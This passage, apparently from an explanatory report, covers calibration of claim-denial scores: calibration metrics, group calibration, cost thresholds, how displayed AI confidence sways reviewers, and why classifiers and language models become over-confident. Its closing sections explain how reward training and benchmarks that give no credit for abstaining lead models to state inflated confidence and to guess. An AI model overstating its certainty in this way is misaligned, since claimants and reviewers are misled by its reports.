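Here *s* is the model's score and *p* is the actual probability that a claim with that score is not payable. The analyst estimates *a* and *b* by logistic regression, with the reviewers' decisions as the outcome and the log-odds of the score as the only predictor. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* estimates the slope this way for cancer risks.

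The slope *b* is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept *a* is ideally 0, and a negative value means the model over-predicts. Analysts usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, to measure over-prediction separately from the spread of the scores.

The earlier examples fit this scheme exactly. Model B's odds were the square of the true odds, so its slope is 0.5 and its intercept is 0. Model C's odds were 3.9 times too high, so its slope is 1 and its intercept is −1.36, the negative of the natural logarithm of 3.9.

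If each of the 2,000 claims has its band's average score, the insurer's model has a slope of 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.69. Its intercept is −0.13, so it over-predicts only slightly, and its main fault is over-confidence. A model can have both faults to a serious degree. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Austria. Its slope was also 0.63, but its intercept was −1.04.

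Small samples make these numbers unreliable. In *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, a test on 160 women, 23 of whom had gestational diabetes, gave a calibration slope of 0.56 with an interval from 0.11 to 1.09. With an interval that wide, the scores could be anything from useless to slightly cautious.

The sign of the intercept also causes confusion. The same diabetes study reports an intercept of −1.83 and interprets it as underestimation, but by the usual convention it means overestimation. The study's other figures support the usual reading. It reports a prevalence of 14.7% and an average gap of 0.341 between predicted and observed risk, which is possible only if the average prediction was at least 19%, higher than the prevalence.

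Van Calster and colleagues warn that a good slope and intercept don't guarantee a good curve. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 to equal numbers of claims, and the observed shares are 0.06, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.94. The model is over-confident by 10 points at 0.30 and 0.70 and under-confident by 4 points at 0.10 and 0.90. Yet the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.01, both close to ideal, because the straight line averages out these opposite errors.

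The slope alone can mislead even more, since model C has a perfect slope but every one of its scores is wrong. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, looked at 40 medical papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly treated it as a measure of calibration.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of claims:

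ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*o*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

For bin *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of claims, *o*ₖ is the observed share and *s*ₖ is the average score. *N* is the total number of claims. In the insurer's sample, the five gaps are 0.04, 0.03, 0, 0.09 and 0.15, and their average weighted by bin size is 0.061.

The most confident denials are wrong four times as often as the model predicts, even though the average error is only six points. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap and averages across all the bins. Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza criticize it in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework* because a reader can't tell from it whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, or in which range of scores. They propose separate indices for each direction and each range. A simpler companion is the maximum calibration error, the largest single gap, which is 0.15 here. It correctly identifies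 the top band in this sample, but in a small sample it may only identify the bin with the fewest claims.

The ECE also changes with the bins, even when the model and the claims stay the same. If the analyst merged the first four bands of the insurer's sample, the ECE would fall from 0.061 to 0.043, because the low band's error partly cancels the error at 0.70. With a single bin, it would be 0.017, the difference between the average score and the overall rate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors can cancel within any bin, so narrow bins only partly protect against this.

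The choice of bins especially affects results for language models because their stated confidence tends to bunch at a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a test of general knowledge differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. Most answers had a stated confidence of 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a boundary could move a large share of them into another bin. If an insurer's system produces scores like these, plotting one point for each distinct score avoids the problem.

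The ECE also depends on sample size. Chance puts even a perfectly calibrated model's points slightly off the diagonal, and because the ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these gaps add up instead of cancelling. With the insurer's distribution of scores, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.014 on average for 2,000 claims and about 0.045 for 200. An ECE of 0.061 is therefore good evidence of miscalibration in the larger sample but weak evidence in the smaller one.

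Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data modelled on image classifiers. They generated a million samples of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated model, and the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. Equal-count bins were less biased. They also tested a version that keeps adding equal-count bins while the observed shares rise from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods. With the usual ECE, they chose the same method as with their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and with the new version they did so for seven.

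Real data show a similar pattern. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples from 771 test sentences used to study gender bias in language models. The average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 and 0.240 in samples of 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The standard deviation fell partly because samples of 500 from a pool of 771 share most of their sentences.

According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), nobody can reliably estimate the exact calibration error without making assumptions about the shape of the curve, however much data they have and however they choose the bins. The binned version is a weaker test, and its estimate is biased, though the bias becomes negligible when each bin has many cases. A reported ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins, the method used to choose them and the sample size, and two models'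 ECEs are comparable only if all three match.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome *y* is 1 if the claim is not payable and 0 if it is:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*s* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the model gives a 0.95 probability that a claim isn't payable, it adds a penalty of 0.0025 when the claim isn't payable and 0.9025 when it is. The insurer's model has a Brier score of 0.179. Brier's original version gives values twice as large, so comparing published figures requires checking which version each one uses.

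That number mixes calibration with two other things. When scores take only a few distinct values, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts, where *o* without a subscript is the overall share of claims that are not payable:

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*o*ₖ − *s*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the model separates groups of claims with different rates, and it is subtracted because greater separation is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the mix of claims, so it is the same for any model. For the insurer, the sum is 0.006 − 0.065 + 0.239, which comes to 0.179 when calculated from the unrounded parts.

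Miscalibration contributes only about 3% of the Brier score, and correcting it perfectly would improve the score from 0.179 to 0.173. An operator who looked only at the Brier score might conclude that calibration was hardly worth fixing, even though the top band had 60 more wrongful denials than the system's confidence scores implied.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across lines of business. Where only 7% of requests aren't payable, a model that scored every request 0.07 would have a Brier score of 0.065. That looks far better than 0.179, but only because so few requests aren't payable.

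When scores are continuous, the three-part formula is no longer exact, because claims within a bin have different scores. Dimitriadis and colleagues make it exact again by replacing the bins with the isotonic curve. For the rain forecasts in Niamey, a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 a forecaster would have scored by stating the average frequency of rain every day. The model separated wet days from dry ones, with a resolution of 0.044, but its miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed that benefit.

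### A calibrated model can be useless

A model that scored every claim at 0.393 would be perfectly calibrated on the audit sample. Its calibration curve would be a single point on the diagonal, and its ECE would be 0. Its slope couldn't be calculated, because fitting a line requires scores that vary. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the model would recommend paying all 2,000 claims, including the 786 (39.3%) that weren't payable.

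The other measures show the problem. The AUC would be 0.5, and the Brier score would be 0.239, because resolution is zero. The insurer's over-confident model has a better Brier score, 0.179. For this reason, Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting the ECE with a measure such as the Brier score.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calculates the loss from giving different kinds of cases the same score. Adapted to claims, its example has two equally common types, one not payable 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and a model that scores every claim at 0.5. The model is calibrated because half of all the claims aren't payable. Its Brier score is 0.25, while a model that scored the two types at 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes entirely from scoring both types the same, and no calibration curve would reveal it.

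### Calibration by group

In that example, the score is 40 points too low for one type of claim and 40 points too high for the other, and the errors cancel. Errors can also cancel in a model that does separate claims well. Suppose an insurer receives equal numbers of typed and handwritten files, and its model gives every claim a score of either 0.20 or 0.80.

| Denial score | Typed files not payable | Handwritten files not payable | All files not payable |
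|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 200 of 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 450 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 800 of 1,000 |

The overall curve is perfect, with an ECE of 0, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. But the model is under-confident on typed files, with a slope of 1.59, and over-confident on handwritten ones, with a slope of 0.61. Its scores imply 100 wrongful denials in each group, but there are actually 50 for typed files and 150 for handwritten ones. People who submit handwritten files therefore receive three-quarters of the wrongful denials.

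The remedy is to draw a separate curve for each group. Bedford and colleagues recommend assessing medical models by sex, race and ethnicity, and an insurer could add the type of claim, the language of the file and the size of the clinic. An auditor can compare these groups even if the model doesn't use any of these characteristics as inputs.

Checking groups one at a time can still miss errors where groups overlap. Suppose a model gives a set of claims a 0.80 chance of not being payable. The observed share that aren't payable is 90% for typed files from small clinics and handwritten files from large clinics, and 70% for the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, the observed share is 80% for typed files, handwritten files, small clinics and large clinics. The model therefore passes all four checks perfectly, even though its score is ten points too high or too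 low for every combination.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard designed for this problem. It requires the scores to be calibrated, within a stated tolerance, inside every group on a list fixed in advance. The groups may overlap, so the list could include typed files, small clinics, and typed files from small clinics. A longer list catches more errors, but the standard does not guarantee calibration for groups left off it. The strictest version would require correct scores for every possible combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration and consider a utopian goal.

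The number of audited claims limits how many groups can be checked separately. Ten groups with five score bands each make 50 points on the curves, so a sample of 2,000 claims would leave an average of 40 per point. At an observed share of 0.80, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, two or three of the 50 points would fall outside their 95% margins by chance. An operator therefore has to choose the most important groups before looking at the results, and audit extra claims from the small ones.

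## What over-confidence costs when a claim is decided

An over-confident score does the most damage when it changes whether a claim is paid or denied. Whether it does depends on how serious it is to wrongly pay or wrongly deny a claim, and on how close the score is to the point where denying is expected to do less harm than paying.

### When denial is the cheaper choice

Let *p* be the true probability that a claim is not payable. Paying the claim is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C(wrong payment). Denying it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(wrong denial). A correct decision costs nothing, because each cost measures how much worse the mistake is than the right answer. Denial is therefore cheaper only when

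*p* > C(wrong denial) / (C(wrong denial) + C(wrong payment))

If a wrong denial and a wrong payment are equally bad, the threshold for denying a claim is 0.5. If a wrong denial is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. This reasoning is familiar in medicine. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) traces it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when a doctor should test or treat.

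In the audit sample of 2,000 claims, the insurer's model gave 400 claims a 0.95 probability of being not payable, but reviewers found that only 80% of them were not payable. A wrong payment costs 1 unit, and a wrong denial costs 9.

| 400 claims scored at 0.95 | Implied by the scores | Found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Payable | 20 | 80 |
| Not payable | 380 | 320 |
| Cost of denying all 400 | 180 | 720 |
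| Cost of paying all 400 | 380 | 320 |

Denial costs 400 units more than payment, although the scores imply that it costs 200 units less, so the system should have recommended paying. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for the observed share ran from 0.76 to 0.84, well below the threshold of 0.90.

The same 15-point error would not change the decision if the scores were further from the threshold. Suppose the model scored 100 claims at 0.70 and the true share was 0.55. According to the scores, paying the claims would cost 70 units and denying them would cost 270. The actual costs would be 55 and 405, so the insurer should pay either way.

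Few operators could defend an exact figure of nine, but they only need to judge whether the ratio falls within a range. At a probability of 0.95, denial is cheaper if a wrong denial costs less than 19 times as much as a wrong payment. At 0.80, the limit is 4 times. The over-confidence in this band therefore reverses the decision at any ratio between 4 and 19.

For a litigant, the settlement offer serves as the threshold. If the client's $100,000 case is given a 0.7 chance of winning but the true chance is 0.5, then, leaving legal costs aside, the error matters only if the offer is between $50,000 and $70,000.

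*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* uses a measure that averages the gaps between stated and observed frequency, as the ECE does, but multiplies each gap by one cost if the score is too high and another if it is too low. With costs of 9 and 1 respectively, the insurer's five score bands give 0.373. The two bands with overstated scores account for 94% of that, compared with 64% of the ordinary ECE.

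This measure still counts the gap in the band scored at 0.70, even though the insurer should pay those claims regardless of the gap. It is more useful when people act on the score itself, for example to set aside money for future payments. The paper's recalibration methods also push scores towards the less costly kind of error. An operator who applied a threshold of 0.90 to those adjusted scores would count the cost of wrong denials twice.

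### Whose costs count

The insurer and the claimant would set very different thresholds. Suppose the $1,400 knee scan is payable. If the insurer denies it, the chance of an appeal is perhaps 11.5%, the Medicare Advantage rate for 2024. If every such appeal succeeds and costs $200 to handle, a denial costs the insurer an average of 11.5% of $1,600, or $184. That is $1,216 less than paying the claim it owes.

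On those figures, a wrong denial has a negative cost, so the insurer would save money by denying every claim. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, regulators' penalties and lost customers, which make wrong denials expensive. It also counts money owed to the patient as a saving, which an insurer has no right to do. The patient has the opposite incentive. A wrong denial leaves her with the bill or without the scan, while a wrong payment costs her almost nothing because all policyholders share it through their premiums. If she chose the threshold, she would set it close to 1.

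For people who depend on benefits, the losses can be much larger than the sum in dispute. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Michigan introduced in 2013 to find fraudulent unemployment claims. The model led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. A ratio based only on the weekly benefit would leave out that harm.

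An operator can also shift costs onto claimants without changing the model. In a 2024 investigation with the Capitol Forum, ProPublica described an algorithm at EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that reviews prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers. The algorithm estimates a request's chance of approval and either approves it or sends it to nurses and doctors. Former employees said EviCore could increase denials by raising the score needed for automatic approval, for example from 75% to 95%, so that more requests were reviewed. Under some contracts, EviCore kept part of what it saved on care.

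Cigna replied that EviCore used algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams developing them worked separately from the reviewers. If the former employees are right, a calibration test would not have revealed that the threshold was being moved, because moving it does not change the scores. An auditor would need a record of the threshold, the reasons for it and every change to it.

### What the most likely label leaves out

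A threshold is useful only if the probability reaches the person or program applying it. Many systems pass on only the most likely answer. Humpherys and Jones use invented figures to show how this can affect a prior authorization request. In their example, a patient has chest discomfort, and a model gives probabilities for five possible causes. A separate table lists, for each cause, the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days among patients known to have it.

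| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk with this cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar disease | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (reduced blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
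| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

The doctor requests a CT scan to rule out the serious causes, and the insurer covers it if the 30-day risk is at least 2%. The full set of probabilities gives a risk of 5.57%, so the insurer approves the scan. If the request includes only the code for reflux, the insurer's software looks up a risk of 0.1% and denies the scan. That denial is wrong under the insurer's own rule, even though the model correctly ranked reflux as the most likely cause.

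The label causes two errors here. It discards the 30% probability of a serious cause, and it assigns the patient the risk of people known to have reflux, when the model has only predicted it. Some patients labelled as having reflux have a torn aorta, so patients with the label die more often than patients who really have reflux.

A partial list of causes can be just as misleading. If the request includes only the two harmless causes and the software rescales their probabilities to total 100%, the calculated risk is again 0.1%. Listing only the serious causes would give about 18%. Humpherys and Jones recommend reporting how much probability the list omits. If the insurer knew that the unlisted causes had a combined probability of 30% and risks between 10% and 50%, it could place the patient's risk between 3.1% and 15.1% and approve the scan. They also reject a rule that covers the scan only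 if a serious cause is more likely than not. That rule would deny this patient, who has a 30% chance of a serious cause, although the danger justifies a test at a much lower probability.

Sometimes the label is enough. The missing probabilities can change the risk by at most the probability outside the label times the largest difference between the label's risk and any other cause's. For this patient, that is 48% of 49.9 percentage points, or about 24 points, while the label's risk is only 1.9 points below the threshold. The label alone would be safe to rely on if reflux had a probability above about 96%.

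Both that test and the full calculation depend on the probabilities being right. Suppose an over-confident model kept reflux as the most likely cause but cut each serious cause to a third of its true probability, so that the serious causes totaled 10%. The calculated risk would fall to 1.9%, and the insurer would deny the scan even though it had used every probability. The risk table also has to fit the patient, who may be in more or less danger than the average person with the same cause.

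### How displayed confidence affects reviewers

When a person makes the final decision, over-confidence also affects that decision by changing what the person believes. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested this in two experiments. In the first, people had difficulty detecting miscalibrated confidence, and it made them worse at judging when to rely on the AI and led to worse decisions.

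In the second experiment, the researchers told people how well calibrated the AI was. This helped them notice miscalibration, but they then trusted and relied on the AI too little, so their decisions were no better overall. An examiner who is warned that 95% is too high still doesn't know that the right figure is 80%.

More recent experiments show that the confidence an AI displays also affects people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's. This improved calibration for people who had been more over-confident than the AI, but worsened it for over-confident people when the AI was even more over-confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI showed high certainty and 5.6 when it showed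 low certainty. The difference is small, but a supervisor still shouldn't treat an examiner's confidence and the model's confidence as two independent reasons to deny a claim.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displayed confidence led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended considerably on the quality of the explanation.

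Explanations can raise people's confidence without making their decisions more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A fluent explanation for denying a claim could therefore make a reviewer too confident in the denial, just as an inflated confidence percentage could.

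None of these experiments involved insurance claims. The closest evidence comes from a study of caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. The chatbot displayed no confidence scores.

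The chatbots' suggestions helped caseworkers on average. Accuracy was 49% in the control group and 76% with the best chatbots. But on questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, seeing one lowered accuracy from 38% to 20%. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about two-thirds. The correlation between the chatbots' perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, so caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones.

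Wrong suggestions are still common on such questions. The leading model on Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scores 77% on the test's 459 questions about food stamps.

### Whether human review makes up for over-confidence

Insurers often point out that a clinician makes every final denial. If reviewers reliably caught the model's mistakes, its calibration would matter much less. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can correct for an AI's over-confidence. Its 200 participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. In the group with an over-confident AI, correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. These participants initially accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end.

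Examiners rarely get that kind of feedback. Most denied claimants never appeal, and when an appeal succeeds, the result may come months later and go to someone other than the examiner. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback. Their task was also unusually easy to learn, because the AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have spotted its errors 97% of the time. But unlike the participants, who had no evidence of their own, an examiner can read the file, which could make up for some of the missing feedback if there is time.

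Suppose an examiner checks every recommended denial and never reverses a correct one. Even if the examiner's time were free, the examiner would have to catch 45 of the 80 wrong denials before the total cost fell below that of paying all 400 claims. An examiner who caught 60, but mistakenly paid 16 claims that weren't payable, would bring the cost down to 196 units, much less than the cost of paying or denying every claim.

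Human review can therefore be very worthwhile, but only if examiners catch enough of the system's errors, and the operator has to measure how many they catch. The food-stamp caseworkers gave the right answer only about one time in five after a wrong suggestion. Their questions were hard and had four or five options, so that figure doesn't apply directly to pay-or-deny decisions, but it doesn't support assuming that examiners would catch more than half of the errors.

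Reviewers' opinion of a tool is poor evidence that it helps them. In a randomized trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado, Magesh and colleagues tested an AI system that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The staff who used it rated it highly, but their work was no better or faster than that of a control group without it.

Working conditions also matter. ProPublica reports that Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour. An employer can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the system, as naviHealth's reported target for lengths of stay might have done. Where scores determine which files reach an examiner, nobody reviews the rest, so a poorly calibrated score can cause harm before anyone sees the file.

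*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make their own judgement before they see the recommendation, have a manageable workload, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It also recommends auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. If the system stores each examiner's first judgement, the auditor can count how often examiners changed a correct payment to a wrong denial after seeing the recommendation.

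## Why trained classifiers and language models are over-confident

The insurer's model gave 400 claims a score of 0.95, but only 80% of them were not payable. A gap like that can arise while the developer is still building the model, even if the model never sees unfamiliar claims and the incoming claims don't change.

### Overfitting and long training

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training claims as well as real ones. Suppose eight past claims share an unusual pair of procedure and diagnosis codes, and none was payable. If the true rate of non-payable claims for that pair is 80%, all eight would be non-payable by chance about one time in six (0.8⁸ is 0.17). A flexible model may still give every later claim with that pair a probability close to 1 of being non-payable. Claims data contain many small groups, and some have unanimous records by luck, so the model's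 scores become too extreme at both ends. This produces a calibration slope below 1, which Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tipping the Balance* as a sign of overfitting.

Long training can make over-confidence worse. Developers often fit a classifier by minimizing its log loss, which for each claim is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Suppose a model correctly recommends denying 100 training claims, but denial is correct for only 80 in 100 similar new claims. Further training can still reduce the loss by moving *q* closer to 1 on the training claims, which can raise the model's confidence on the new claims above 80%.

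| Score for these claims | Log loss on training claims | Log loss on new claims | Over-confidence on new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 15 points |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 19 points |

Further training moves the score down the table, because only a more extreme score can still reduce the loss on these training claims. The recommendation is still denial and is still right for 80% of new claims, so a developer who watches only accuracy will see nothing wrong.

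Developers can stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, but this only partly protects calibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss of an image classifier into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly the model separates the classes. The two errors reached their lowest points at different stages of training, and neither was at its lowest when the total loss was. The researchers propose choosing the stopping point by refinement error alone and correcting calibration afterwards, for instance by temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number before converting them back to probabilities.

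Claim files consist largely of codes, dates and amounts, and the usual models for such data are ensembles of decision trees. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained two kinds on five public datasets, none of them about insurance claims. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier trees left. Its calibration worsened with more rounds, with average ECE rising from 0.061 after 10 rounds to 0.125 after 500. A random forest averages the predictions of separately built trees. Its calibration improved with more trees, with ECE falling from 0.062 with 5 trees to 0.024 with 300.

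The common belief that neural networks are over-confident comes in large part from Guo and colleagues, who observed in 2017 that the networks of the time were often badly calibrated. They also noticed that log loss began to worsen earlier in training than accuracy did. According to Berta and colleagues, later studies by Minderer and colleagues (2021) and Tao and colleagues (2024) found that calibration varies considerably with a network's architecture and training. The 2017 result is a reason to test a new claims model, but an insurer can't infer from it whether, or by how much, that model is over-confident.

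### Rebalancing rare outcomes

Fraudulent claims are rare. *From prediction to trust* (Salem, 2025) used 15,420 US motor claims, of which 923 (6%) were labelled fraudulent. A model that classified every claim as honest would be 94% accurate but would detect no fraud.

Developers often rebalance the training data until half the cases are fraudulent. They may discard honest claims (undersampling), repeat fraudulent ones (oversampling), or create artificial fraudulent claims by interpolating between similar real ones (SMOTE). The model then learns from data in which fraud is far more common than in practice, so its fraud scores can be too high.

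If rebalancing changed only the proportions, a formula can undo the effect. Let *s* be the model's score, π the true rate of fraud and *t* the rate in the rebalanced data. The corrected probability is

*p* = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*), where *r* = π / *t* and *u* = (1 − π) / (1 − *t*)

Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent, the developer trained the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, and a claim scores 0.80. Then *r* is 0.1, *u* is 1.9, and *p* is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.38), or 0.17. Of every 100 claimants with this score, 83 are honest, not the 20 that the score implies. Rebalancing multiplied the odds of every score by 19, which is a much more severe form of model C's fault.

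Salem's motor claims show the effect in insurance data. When three types of neural network were trained on the original data, their average fraud scores were all close to the true rate of 6%. After oversampling or SMOTE, the averages were between 12% and 25%, calculated here from the reported means for honest and fraudulent claims. The rebalanced models caught more fraud, and their scores varied more on claims they got wrong, which Salem interprets as a better signal of when the models are unreliable. But the paper reports no calibration curve or ECE, and average scores two to four times the true rate point to worse calibration.

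A single fraudulent claim cannot show that a model's low fraud score was over-confident. In one example, Salem treats the original model's score of 0.046 as over-confident because the claim turned out to be fraudulent. But about one in 22 claims that a perfectly calibrated model scores at 0.046 will be fraudulent. To show that the score was too low, we would need the fraud rate among all claims with that score.

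Rebalancing also harmed calibration in wider comparisons, though by very different amounts. Across Liu's five datasets and two kinds of model, the average ECE was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Each method changed the AUC by less than 0.02. Andersen and colleagues compared models with and without rebalancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing raised the Brier score by between 0.029 and 0.080, and no method consistently improved the AUC.

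Liu's worst result came from a dataset in which only 34 of 2,417 cases were positive. Undersampling left about 50 training cases and raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set, because a balanced random subsample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that subsample was also half positive, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. A model that had learned only that half the cases were positive would score every case at 0.5 and have an ECE of about 0.49. Isolating the effect of size would require training on 50 cases with the original proportion of positives.

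The correction formula also failed when Liu applied it to boosted trees trained with SMOTE. The ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while fitting an isotonic curve to held-out data lowered it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the artificial cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, whereas the formula assumes that only its frequency changes. The formula may also have overcorrected, because it assumes that the model's probabilities reflect the whole shift to a 50% rate. SMOTE's small effect on the ECE suggests that these models' probabilities reflected only part of it.

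An insurer that wants to catch more fraud can usually do so more simply by lowering the cut-off of a well-calibrated model than by rebalancing. Andersen and colleagues point out that this often raises sensitivity as much as rebalancing does, without changing the probabilities.

Researchers have seldom checked for this damage. Salem's table of 24 earlier works on insurance fraud detection records no assessment of uncertainty or calibration for any of them, although ten used or reviewed rebalancing. The wider literature is similar. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) uses published scores such as AUC, recall and precision to count how often new methods beat the original SMOTE, and none of these scores measures calibration.

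### Three kinds of language-model confidence

A language model can read a claim file as text and write a recommendation. An operator can get a confidence figure from the model in several ways, and the figures may disagree.

The first source is token probabilities. The model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the reply has to be "pay" or "deny", dividing the probability of "deny" by the combined probability of both words gives a denial score, which can be badly calibrated. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about US case law. Before any training on the task, 43.6% of the model's answers were right and its ECE was 0.504. If all of that calibration error was over-confidence, its average confidence was about 94%.

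Stated confidence is a figure the model writes in its answer, such as "95% confident". The model generates this figure the same way it generates the rest of its text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the accuracy of the model's past answers. Nothing makes the figure reliable unless training has rewarded figures that match results.

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that are the same. If an operator submits a file ten times and the model recommends denial nine times, the agreement is 90%. This works only if the software chooses tokens with some randomness, because otherwise the answers will be nearly identical. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that misreads an exclusion the same way every time will have 100% agreement.

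The difference between these measures matters most for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Such a model might recommend denying a claim in seven of ten runs and paying it in three, yet give its final word, "deny" or "pay", a token probability of 0.99 in every run. An operator who looked at only one run would see near-certainty, even though agreement across the ten runs is 70%.

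### Training that favours firm answers

Language models first learn to predict text by minimizing log loss, which favours accurate probabilities. If 80% of claims with a certain description aren't payable, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives "deny" a probability of 0.80, as the table of log losses showed.

Later training may reward something else. Suppose the developer gives the model one point for a correct recommendation and nothing for a wrong one, and the model recommends denying these claims with probability *q*. Its expected score is

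0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

The score is highest when *q* is 1. Training to maximize the score pushes the token probability of "deny" up to 1 and makes repeated answers unanimous, but the recommendation is still wrong for one claim in five.

Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. People choose between pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If raters choose "deny" for most of these claims, training pushes the model to recommend it nearly every time, though developers often limit the change by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If raters prefer firm answers to hedged ones, the model will also learn to state high confidence whether or not it is usually right. This argument is inferred from how the training works, and the size of the effect has to be measured for each model. Some developers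 train on outcomes instead. Demir reports that the company TypeSafe trains Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, to match its probabilities to results.

Tests can also reward guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) examines four widely used tests of language models and finds that all of them give zero points for declining to answer. On a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when unsure. Kalai and colleagues, whose work Demir summarizes, argue that such scoring is one reason language models still give false answers.

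A large penalty for wrong answers would make answering worthwhile only at high confidence, just as serious consequences for a wrong denial raise the threshold for denying a claim. A claims system declines to answer by referring the claim, which a system limited to recommending payment or denial can't do.

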